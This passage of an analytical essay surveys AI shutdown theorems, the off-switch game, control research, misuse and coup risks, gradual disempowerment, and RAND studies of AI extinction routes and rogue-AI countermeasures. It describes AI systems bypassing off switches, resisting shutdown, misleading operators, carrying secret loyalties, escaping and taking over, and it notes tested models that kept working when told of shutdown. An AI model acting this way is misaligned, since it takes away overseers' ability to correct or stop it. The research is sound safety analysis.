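A more confident robot tolerates less human error. If it is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it will wait only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. With these payoffs, the robot defers as long as it expects the human to make fewer mistakes than it would make by acting alone. If it is certain that the plan is good, any chance of human error makes it bypass the switch.

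People don't always want a robot to let itself be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot could come to see adults in much the same way. As it learns more about what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them. Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure of people's wishes to be much use.

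The result also depends on the robot having no source of information about the plan other than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to shut down.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who have private information. Even a perfectly rational human will sometimes stop a good plan if only the robot knows why it is good, which gives the robot the same reason to bypass the human as a human mistake would. A superintelligence would presumably know many things that people don't, so it could often have this reason.

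The game's biggest assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. If developers can't build a machine with this goal, the theorem doesn't apply.

### Later theorems on shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem covers machines that may have entirely different goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out its six assumptions. Five are fairly standard requirements of rational choice, such as consistent preferences and planning by working backwards from later choices. The sixth is that whether the machine has tampered with its shutdown button matters to it only because of what follows.

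Under these assumptions, a machine will try to stop people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. The theorem allows a machine to ignore the button only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

Thorstad objects that this leaves out the effect of asking the machine to stop, which gives it evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the robot in the earlier example is 95% sure that its plan is good, and the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten. When the human asks it to stop, the chance that the plan is bad rises from 5% to 32%. The robot still expects to do better by continuing if a bad plan is worth −10, but it should stop if a bad plan is worth −100. A helpful machine therefore has more reason to obey the request when the possible disaster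 is worse.

This works only if the machine counts harm to people as bad. A machine that doesn't care about people would learn from the request that somebody is about to press the button, but the request would give it no reason to stop. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could assume such indifference, but says they would have to defend the assumption, and that Thornley's theorem doesn't justify it. A machine that sometimes disobeys is still very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thorstad compares it to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but "will not eat me". He is right about the theorem, but the comparison with the dog is less reassuring, since people have bred dogs for thousands of years and have no comparable experience with advanced AI.

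A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gives a reason to expect that a trained machine may avoid being shut down. They assume that the machine is equally likely to learn any set of goals that would have produced the best possible behaviour in training. It then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or go to a state that it can keep returning to. Each set of goals that favours shutdown has a counterpart that swaps the values of those two outcomes, and a machine with the counterpart goals avoids shutdown if it cares enough about the future. The machine therefore has at most an even chance of shutting down, and adding more states that it can keep returning to can make that chance arbitrarily small.

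Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Somebody who has learned not to steal will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, though not perfectly. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training will teach machines to accept shutdown when it matters. In tests, some models have kept working after learning that they were about to be shut down.

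Obeying the button isn't always enough either, since a machine could hide the reasons for pressing it. *Human Control* (2023) takes this into account and represents the problem as a chain in which the machine acts, the human responds, and the machine then decides whether to shut down. The machine solves the problem if the human can expect to end up no worse off than if no machine were running. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a related standard by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, under which the machine must also make sure that people order a shutdown whenever continuing would do more harm than good. This standard would rule out a machine that misleads its operators and then obeys them.

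*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a game in which a machine that is trying to help can block or cause its own shutdown. Uncertainty also plays a part in the off-switch game. A machine with incomplete preferences has no ranking between some outcomes. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one thing to matter more than any amount of another, so a shutdown order, for instance, could outrank any amount of finished work.

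Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained small systems along the lines of Thornley's theorem. In their 2026 experiments, as Thorstad describes them, a simulated agent collected coins on a grid and could lengthen the game by stepping on a button. The training rewarded it for collecting as many coins as possible in the time it had and for favoring neither longer nor shorter games. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

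Thorstad objects that indifference to time can greatly reduce what an agent achieves. Suppose an agent could collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long game and get 100. The indifferent agent would choose each game half the time and average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness would still give both a perfect score, because it compares an agent only with the best possible result for the same length of game. They acknowledge the gap. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely machines are to resist shutdown without this training, and neither the theorems nor the coin games measure that likelihood.

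### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy says that computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before they put resources into it, and that nobody has done this for controlling AI. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that control is possible. In Nautilus, he and the lawyer Tam Hunt also argue that companies should have to show that their AI products are safe before releasing them.

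The demand on companies is easier to defend because they choose to take the risk, and most of the people who would suffer have no say. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that developers should have to demonstrate that an AI is safe if it exceeds certain levels of risk or capability, and they compare such AI to aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices.

But regulators don't ask aircraft makers to prove that a crash is impossible. Yampolskiy and Hunt ask for something close to such a proof for AI, because they think probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when so much is at stake. Yet the size of the probability matters a great deal. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to 63% over a century, while an annual chance of one in a million adds up to about 0.01%. Their argument is stronger over very long periods, because any constant risk eventually makes catastrophe almost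 certain. But the total risk could stay small if the annual risk fell fast enough.

Asking researchers for a proof before they start is much less reasonable, because doing the research is how they would find one. The lack of a proof is also little evidence of whether control is possible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks early failures are weak evidence that a problem is hard unless they produce proofs of impossibility. Yampolskiy himself claims that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. As Yudkowsky pointed out, such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. The evidence for his claim mostly shows that control can't be perfect.

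If control is impossible, the most useful research would be on how to avoid building systems that people can't control. Yampolskiy suggests looking for the boundary between controllable and uncontrollable systems, using collections of narrow AI systems instead of one general system, and considering moratoriums and partial bans. A convincing proof might help people agree on such limits because, as Christiano notes, nobody wants to build an unaligned AI. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Hunt argues for a global pause on frontier AI development. He reports that Yampolskiy thinks looking for solutions might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, an estimate that is hard to reconcile with a proof that controllable AI can't exist.

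If control is possible, the main problem is to keep it from reducing performance so much that companies won't use it. A company whose control method halves its system's performance may lose to a competitor that skips the method. Researchers would need to reduce that loss, write better specifications and world models, and find out whether methods that work in coin games also work on systems that have a concept of an off switch. People would also have to decide who gets to use the controls.

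Nobody yet knows which of these is true, so it makes sense to favour work that would help in either case. If researchers found out which kinds of AI system people can verify, developers would know what they can safely build, and governments would know what to restrict if the list is short. Researchers can also test the assumptions behind the shutdown theorems, for example by checking whether a system treats a request to stop as evidence that its plan is bad, even when it is confident in the plan. Until there are better answers, Yampolskiy's advice to keep an "undo" button for any decision to put AI in charge is sensible, whether or not his proofs are right.

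## Catastrophe under human control, and what each line of research could prevent

Even if every AI system had an "undo" button that always worked, a cultist who wants a plague or a general planning a coup could still use such a system. Better control over AI wouldn't prevent a catastrophe that the person in control intends, or one that builds up as millions of people use controllable AI systems to compete with each other. The value of controllability research therefore depends partly on how much of the danger comes from these two kinds of catastrophe.

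### Control as a subsidiary goal

Nielsen thinks people have worried too much about whether a superintelligence would escape control and too little about what it would make possible. Deep scientific knowledge is dual-use, meaning that people can use it to help or to harm. Quantum mechanics helped lead to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doesn't think people could have had the benefits without the danger. An AI system that greatly sped up science would speed up dangerous discoveries too. He fears most that it would find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet, but one candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise these bacteria.

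Developers can train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, but in *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) expects these guardrails to fail. People would have to agree on which answers are too dangerous to give, and armies, companies and open-source developers won't agree. Training a system to understand nature doesn't require such agreement, because reality determines whether an answer is right. Nielsen gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. The institute left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model is very bad at generating viruses that infect people. But the institute released the model openly, so anyone can train it on the missing viruses. Developers of gene therapies have a good reason to do this, because they need viruses that can infect human cells and evade the immune system.

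Nielsen concludes that the main goal is to make superintelligence safe for humanity and that control is secondary. He compares alignment researchers to a swimmer with weak arms, who needs to strengthen them but won't reach the Olympics by doing only that. He also compares an aligned AI system to a "safe" match. Societies protect themselves from fire mostly with better materials, alarms and building codes, rather than with safer matches. This protection cost the United States an estimated $273 billion in 2014, and fires still caused $55 billion in losses.

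Nielsen's most controversial claim is that alignment work may make a catastrophe more likely. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kinds they prefer. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s because he was concerned about safety. It later made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, which helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. Nielsen accepts that such methods reduce the danger of losing control, at least in the short term. But he argues that companies will pay for them anyway, because customers want systems that behave well. He calls this market-supplied safety and thinks people who want to help should work on what the market won't pay for, such as governance, defences against dangerous technologies, or slowing AI down.

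Two parts of this argument conflict. If companies would get the alignment work done anyway, a researcher who joins them adds little safety but also does little to speed up the race. The history of ChatGPT also doesn't show how much later the race would have started without Christiano's method. Nielsen's criticism applies much better to work that makes products more attractive than to work that doesn't, such as research on shutdown theorems. He admits that he doesn't know what would work instead.

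### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen's argument is a version of the one in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

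The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

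Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to use one, but in a large population that is enough to destroy many cities.
- In "safe first strike", a few powerful states can each destroy the others and have a strong reason to attack before their rivals do.
- In "worse global warming", a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and together they cause devastation.
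- In "surprising strangelets", scientists run an experiment that they reasonably believe is safe, and it destroys the planet.

None of these scenarios requires an AI that disobeys anyone. Nielsen treats a rogue superintelligence as a special case of the wider problem of dangerous technologies.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. His version also covers expensive destructive technologies, whereas Nielsen is mainly concerned with cheap ones. In his 2026 talk, Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with technology and institutions. The great powers couldn't have threatened humanity's existence in 1900, but by 1960 they plausibly could.

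If the hypothesis is true, blocking individual routes to catastrophe won't be enough. Bostrom supports several such precautions, including having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesizer, but he expects them to give only partial protection against some dangerous technologies. General protection against something like easy nukes would require constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere, which would be extremely useful to anyone who wanted to seize power.

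### Seizing power with obedient machines

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the research organisation's 2025 report, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI, even in an established democracy. In most coups so far, the plotters have needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some could refuse. A leader whose AI workforce was loyal to nobody else would need them much less. A plotter might also build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would serve their users normally until the plotter needed them. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the AI abilities most useful for a coup.

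In such a coup, the AI systems could be fully under the control of the wrong people. If the new regime could keep power permanently, the coup might be an existential catastrophe even without mass death.

In the full *AI-enabled coups* report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share advanced systems with several groups. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Checking for secret loyalties is a form of controllability research, because testers face much the same problem whether a system secretly serves a plotter or secretly has its own goals. Sharing access is harder to reconcile with Nielsen's argument, because it makes a coup more difficult but gives more people the means to cause other disasters.

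### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that no person or machine plans. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though less obviously, that these systems can't run without people. Businesses need people as workers and customers. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

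AI could remove this dependence even without a sudden leap in its abilities. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that gave AI systems more authority. Students and employers would stop investing in skills that they expected AI to have soon. As wages shrank relative to the economy, people would lose power as consumers, and governments funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that rely on oil revenue, which can become less responsive to their people. If AI also ran the police and the army, people would lose the option of revolt. Companies that profited from the change could spend money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for governments or voters to stop them.

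In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise focuses much of its prevention outside the AI system, on managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

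Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who saw themselves losing influence would organise, and governments might change course. People could also react before AI was capable of displacing them, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. Jedlička therefore expects more conflict and more abrupt change than in a gradual decline.

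This makes a smooth loss of power unlikely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice what was happening or coordinate to stop it, and that a booming economy could hide their loss of influence. Resistance would be much more likely to work early, because strikes put little pressure on employers who no longer need the workers.

### Replies from those who put control first

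Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, replies that alignment is the goal if a single superintelligence comes to dominate the world. There would then be no rival systems for other people to misuse, and almost everything would depend on what the dominant one was trying to do. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and that companies already supply plenty of it. He thinks alignment work has probably brought such a system closer but also made it less likely to arise, and he calls the question "genuinely very complicated".

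A controllable superintelligence could also help prevent misuse. It might recognise dangerous technologies early and refuse to develop anything that human institutions couldn't handle. People have sometimes recognised such technologies early too. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first nuclear explosion. But his foresight didn't prevent the bomb, and the American government eventually set out to build one after he and Albert Einstein warned it.

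Defence against misuse will depend increasingly on AI, as Nielsen acknowledges, and people can't rely on defensive systems they can't control. An uncontrolled AI also might not need a recipe for ruin to cause a catastrophe. If AI systems ran farms, power stations and large numbers of robots, they could cut people off from food and electricity, which better vaccines wouldn't prevent.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider loss of control the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon. But they also list misuse, war and the permanent establishment of a harmful regime as separate dangers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began with technical alignment research and now concentrates more on policy. They rated the risks that would remain under four strategies:

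| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt to advanced AI development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings come from two people who already favoured a halt, but they help show why concern about misuse isn't necessarily a reason against putting control first. A halt would reduce both dangers, and Nielsen also supports a pause, among other approaches. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be hard to carry out and wouldn't be a complete strategy. They are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology instead, because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

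### A worked comparison

Probability theory gives a simple way to compare the two lines of research. If C is a catastrophe and U is loss of control, the total risk is

P(C) = P(U)P(C|U) + P(not U)P(C|not U).

P(C|U) is the chance of catastrophe if people lose control, and P(C|not U) is the chance if they don't. The second covers misuse and any other catastrophe that happens while people are still in control.

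The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, a 30% chance of catastrophe if they do, and a 5% chance if they don't. Controllability researchers could halve the chance of losing control. Scenario researchers could instead find and close a route to catastrophe, perhaps one using a type of pathogen, that accounts for a third of the risk whether or not people lose control.

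| Action | Risk with loss of control | Risk without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.060 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Halve P(U) | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.030 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.075 |
| Close the route, with no substitution | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.067 |
| Close the route, with full substitution by an uncontrolled AI | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.087 |

Halving the chance of losing control cuts the total risk by only a quarter, because people who stay in control can still cause a catastrophe. Closing the route cuts the risk more if nothing replaces it. But if an uncontrolled AI can switch to something equally deadly, closing the route reduces only the risk from people, and controllability research cuts the total risk more. With these numbers, the two reduce the risk equally if the AI can make up about 42% of what it lost when the route was closed.

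People can also switch to another route when one is closed. If human groups could do this as easily as the AI could, closing the route would achieve nothing and the total would return to 0.100. The cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Its limited success with all of these suggests that people find it much harder to succeed at a new route than to decide to try one, though AI might make it easier.

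A larger misuse branch can also reverse the result. If the chance of catastrophe under human control were 15% instead of 5%, the total risk would start at 0.180. Halving P(U) would reduce it to 0.165, while closing the route would reduce it to 0.140, even if an uncontrolled AI fully replaced that route with another. The two measures reduce the total risk equally when the chance of catastrophe under human control is about 8%.

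The comparison so far assumes that both projects would work equally well for the same effort, but one may be much more tractable. If the effort needed to close the route could instead reduce P(U) only from 20% to 18%, the total would fall from 0.100 to 0.095, which is worse than closing the route with full AI substitution.

The formula can also represent Nielsen's claim that alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities. If the work that halved P(U) also raised the chance of catastrophe under human control from 5% to about 7.8%, the benefit would disappear.

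But the two branches affect each other, which a single set of probabilities doesn't show. Somebody who used AI to stage a coup would have to give it great power with little oversight, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. Closing a route to catastrophe might also reduce P(U) if it left an escaped AI with fewer ways to threaten the people trying to stop it. Gradual disempowerment could start under human control, with every owner able to switch off their own system, and end outside it, once nobody could do without these systems. If permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe in itself, some of the risk in P(C|U) doesn't depend on a pathogen or weapon, so closing those routes can't remove it.

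### What each position assumes

Yudkowsky, like Barnett and Scher, expects loss of control to be likely and usually fatal. He would also expect a superintelligence to find another method if people blocked one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that P(U) is 80% and P(C|U) is 90%, with the chance of catastrophe under human control still at 5%. Halving P(U) would reduce the total from 73% to 39%. Closing the route would reduce it by only about a third of a percentage point if an uncontrolled AI could fully replace that route with another. Anyone who accepts those assumptions is right to give individual routes little attention. Yampolskiy also thinks research can't reduce P(U) much, so he wants people to reduce it by not building such systems.

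Nielsen believes that misuse accounts for a large part of the risk and that companies will do much of the available work on control anyway. He favours governance and defences that would work against a wide range of threats over closing routes to catastrophe one at a time, because if a superintelligence could find many recipes for ruin, people using it could also switch easily from a closed route to another. Bostrom makes a similar assumption when he treats targeted measures as only partial protection.

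Davidson and colleagues are also very concerned about what people might do with AI systems they control, but the scenarios they worry about involve governments and AI companies. They can therefore support both rules about who has access to these systems and technical checks for hidden loyalties. Kulveit and colleagues think controlling individual systems would do little to stop humans from losing influence over society, so they would expect alignment research to help less than the worked example suggests.

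The argument in Ricón's essay on Nintil depends on even a hostile AI finding it hard to switch to another route when one is closed. The essay leaves out nanotechnology and the other powers that would make switching easiest. Without them, closing the easiest routes could force an AI to use slower methods that people are more likely to notice. Whether he is right depends on how difficult the remaining routes are, which scenario researchers can study one route at a time.

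## Studies of whether AI could carry out specific routes to extinction

RAND examined three routes to extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, was sceptical that AI could kill everyone. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because people were too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Neither the collapse of society nor the death of nearly everyone counted as extinction. The team studied only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

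One good counterexample would refute this hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it, because there might always be another route. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario could be quite likely to kill everyone and still leave some doubt.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases

The team considered three ways that AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. The team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fallout couldn't contaminate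 all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

This finding depends on the size of today's arsenals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also says that a full nuclear exchange probably would not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter now, but that one would be much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude bigger. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, so arsenals may not stay their current size if AI greatly speeds up industry.

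For pathogens, the team started with the number of survivors. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand. A disease would have to kill about 99.99995% of the world's 8.2 billion people to leave only 4,000.

The survivors would be worse off than their total number suggests, because they would be thinly spread. If survival were random, a city of 10 million would have about 1,000 survivors, while 95% of villages with 500 people would have none. Many survivors would be alone and have to find each other while food and electricity ran out. Communities that shut themselves away before the disease arrived would be much better off, since they would still have their families, skills and stores.

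Isolated communities are the main obstacle to extinction by pathogen in RAND's analysis. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly 100% of the people it infected, and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The AI would then have to infect the people in isolation or kill them some other way, while the power stations and data centres it relied on were probably shutting down. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

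The team's most alarming finding was that manufactured greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide, and some stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would be enough.

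The comparison with plastic shows that industry can produce this much material, but not that anyone could do so in secret. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. Two hundred megatons is about 15,000 times that annual amount. But atmospheric monitoring detects a gas only after its release, so governments would also need to know what chemical plants were making.

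The RAND report calls this scenario a "true extinction threat" and a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis, according to The Sociable. Of the routes studied, this one came closest to refuting the hypothesis, but the report says it's unclear how AI would help bring it about, and AI's contribution was harder to identify than in the other routes.

The team also noted that someone trying to cause extinction could combine several methods, so each would need to kill fewer people. A few scattered groups of survivors would also presumably be more vulnerable to a later natural disaster than eight billion people are. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, points out that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

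### The four abilities and RAND's advice

RAND concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

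Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The first is the most disputed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a badly specified objective or an unsafe institution could cause a catastrophe without any explicit intention to harm people. RAND's claim is reasonable for the three routes it studied, since hunting down isolated communities or secretly making hundreds of megatons of gas would have to be deliberate. The claim is much less convincing for a route RAND didn't examine, in which an AI wrecks the human habitat as a side effect of building.

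Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, all of which would help whether the threat came from AI or from people. He also supports AI safety research, partly because it would prevent lesser but more certain harms. But he opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits. That is a judgement about how much risk the benefits are worth, which a study of whether extinction is feasible can't settle.

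### What Rotterdam can show

Some critics replied that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to these three routes. In choosing them, the researchers were in effect guessing what something much more intelligent than themselves would do. This is a good reason not to treat the study as proof that people would survive a hostile superintelligence, but it doesn't make the work on each route wrong. Anyone who thinks a fourth route is easier can examine it in the same way.

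The critics' other objection was that an AI could take control without killing nearly so many people. They cited the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' roughly nine million people (about 0.013%) and led the country to surrender.

The arithmetic is right, but the ratio leaves out most of what caused the surrender. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion in which more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died. German troops were already in much of the country, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch government had left for London and continued the war from there. Britain didn't surrender during the Blitz, which Germany began later that year and which killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain. As a share of the population, that was about seven times the loss at Rotterdam.

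A single historical case can show that a country may give up after losing a tiny part of its population, but working out how often this happens requires counting the places that kept fighting as well. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tries to avoid this problem by collecting many sets of events that an AI takeover might resemble and using them to form a starting estimate, which people can adjust with their own judgement. Choosing the events still takes a lot of judgement, but readers can at least see which ones are included.

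The critics are right that RAND assessed only extinction and that loss of control could come much earlier. After a permanent takeover, an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone at once. It could find isolated communities over decades, with nobody left to organise a defence, so RAND's main obstacle to a pandemic causing extinction would matter much less. But the AI would still have to run its own power stations and factories before it could do without people. The German occupiers of the Netherlands relied on Dutch officials, police and workers, and an AI in a similar position would have a reason to keep people alive.

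### After an AI has escaped

Vermeer (2025) later turned to loss of control in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examining what the United States could do alone and at short notice about a dangerous AI that had spread to computers around the world. He assumed the AI had three of the four abilities from the earlier study and left out the fourth, persuasion and deception.

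One option was to set off nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions. Ordinary walls would weaken the pulses, and large data centres might be especially well shielded. Other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for an attack and respond with their own weapons.

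Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has many alternative connections, and a shutdown would also cut people off from essential services. Vermeer also considered releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He regarded such programs as speculative and warned that people might lose control of them too.

The paper concluded that no existing technical measure would reliably stop an escaped AI, so preventing an escape was paramount. Controllability researchers would agree, though few would have reached that conclusion by calculating how many nuclear explosions a response would require. The paper deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so it doesn't show that an escaped AI would be unstoppable at an earlier stage.

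### The feasibility of nanotechnology

RAND didn't analyse nanotechnology, although Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use it. Yudkowsky's lower bound depends on nanotechnology, so it matters whether the tiny machines he describes are possible.

Most of the argument goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who proposed "assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These machines, about the size of large molecules, would build things by bringing reactive molecules together in precise positions. An assembler could build almost any stable structure, including another assembler. Drexler warned that self-copying machines might escape and consume living things, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". He set out the physics and engineering in much more detail in *Nanosystems* (1992).

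In 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley raised two objections to assemblers. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would need to guide many atoms at once, but its fingers would also be made of atoms and wouldn't all fit into such a small space. Smalley called this the problem of fat fingers. He also thought the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would often bond to the tool holding it and not come off.

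Smalley also explained why the machines would have to copy themselves to be useful. A single assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 12 grams of carbon. If it contained a billion atoms, it could build a copy of itself in one second. Sixty doublings would produce about 10^18 assemblers in a minute, and together they could make the 12 grams in less than a thousandth of a second. This assumes perfect copying and unlimited energy and raw materials, which real machines wouldn't have.

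Drexler replied that his designs didn't need fingers to hold every atom. A tool could hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right spot, where it would bond through ordinary chemistry. He pointed to enzymes and to ribosomes, the parts of cells that build proteins, as evidence that molecular machines can build precisely. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and make only certain materials. His objection fairly limits the comparison with biology, but it doesn't prove that a different kind of machine couldn't work in a vacuum. Drexler also came to think that factories could use such methods without free-roaming machines that copied themselves.

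Neither man won the argument with an experiment. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines of this kind were possible. A committee of the US National Research Council was less dismissive in 2006. It accepted that calculations about Drexler's systems could be done, but said that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the systems would be. It recommended experiments to connect the theory to something people could build.

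Researchers have made real progress since then, though most of it falls well short of an assembler. IBM researchers had already spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989. Others have since used microscope tips to remove and replace single silicon atoms, and have positioned phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum computers. Biochemists can fold DNA into chosen shapes and use AI to design new proteins. Nobody has publicly shown a machine that can build a wide range of products atom by atom, let alone copy itself.

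In 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* still relied on biology to argue that fast-copying machines without natural predators were possible in theory. Bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves, but not that anyone could build a much more dangerous version, since bacteria have had billions of years to take over the planet and are still competing with each other. A machine that nothing could eat or infect might spread further, which is also the worry about mirror bacteria.

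A superintelligence might design molecular assemblers much faster than people could, but it would probably have to test them, because simulations of chemical reactions contain errors. Somebody would also have to build the first tools with existing equipment. How much experimental work an AI could skip therefore matters more than whether assemblers are possible at all. If it needed years in a laboratory, people would have a chance to notice. Nobody knows how much it could skip, so nanotechnology provides only a weak lower bound on the risk, although the evidence doesn't rule this route out.

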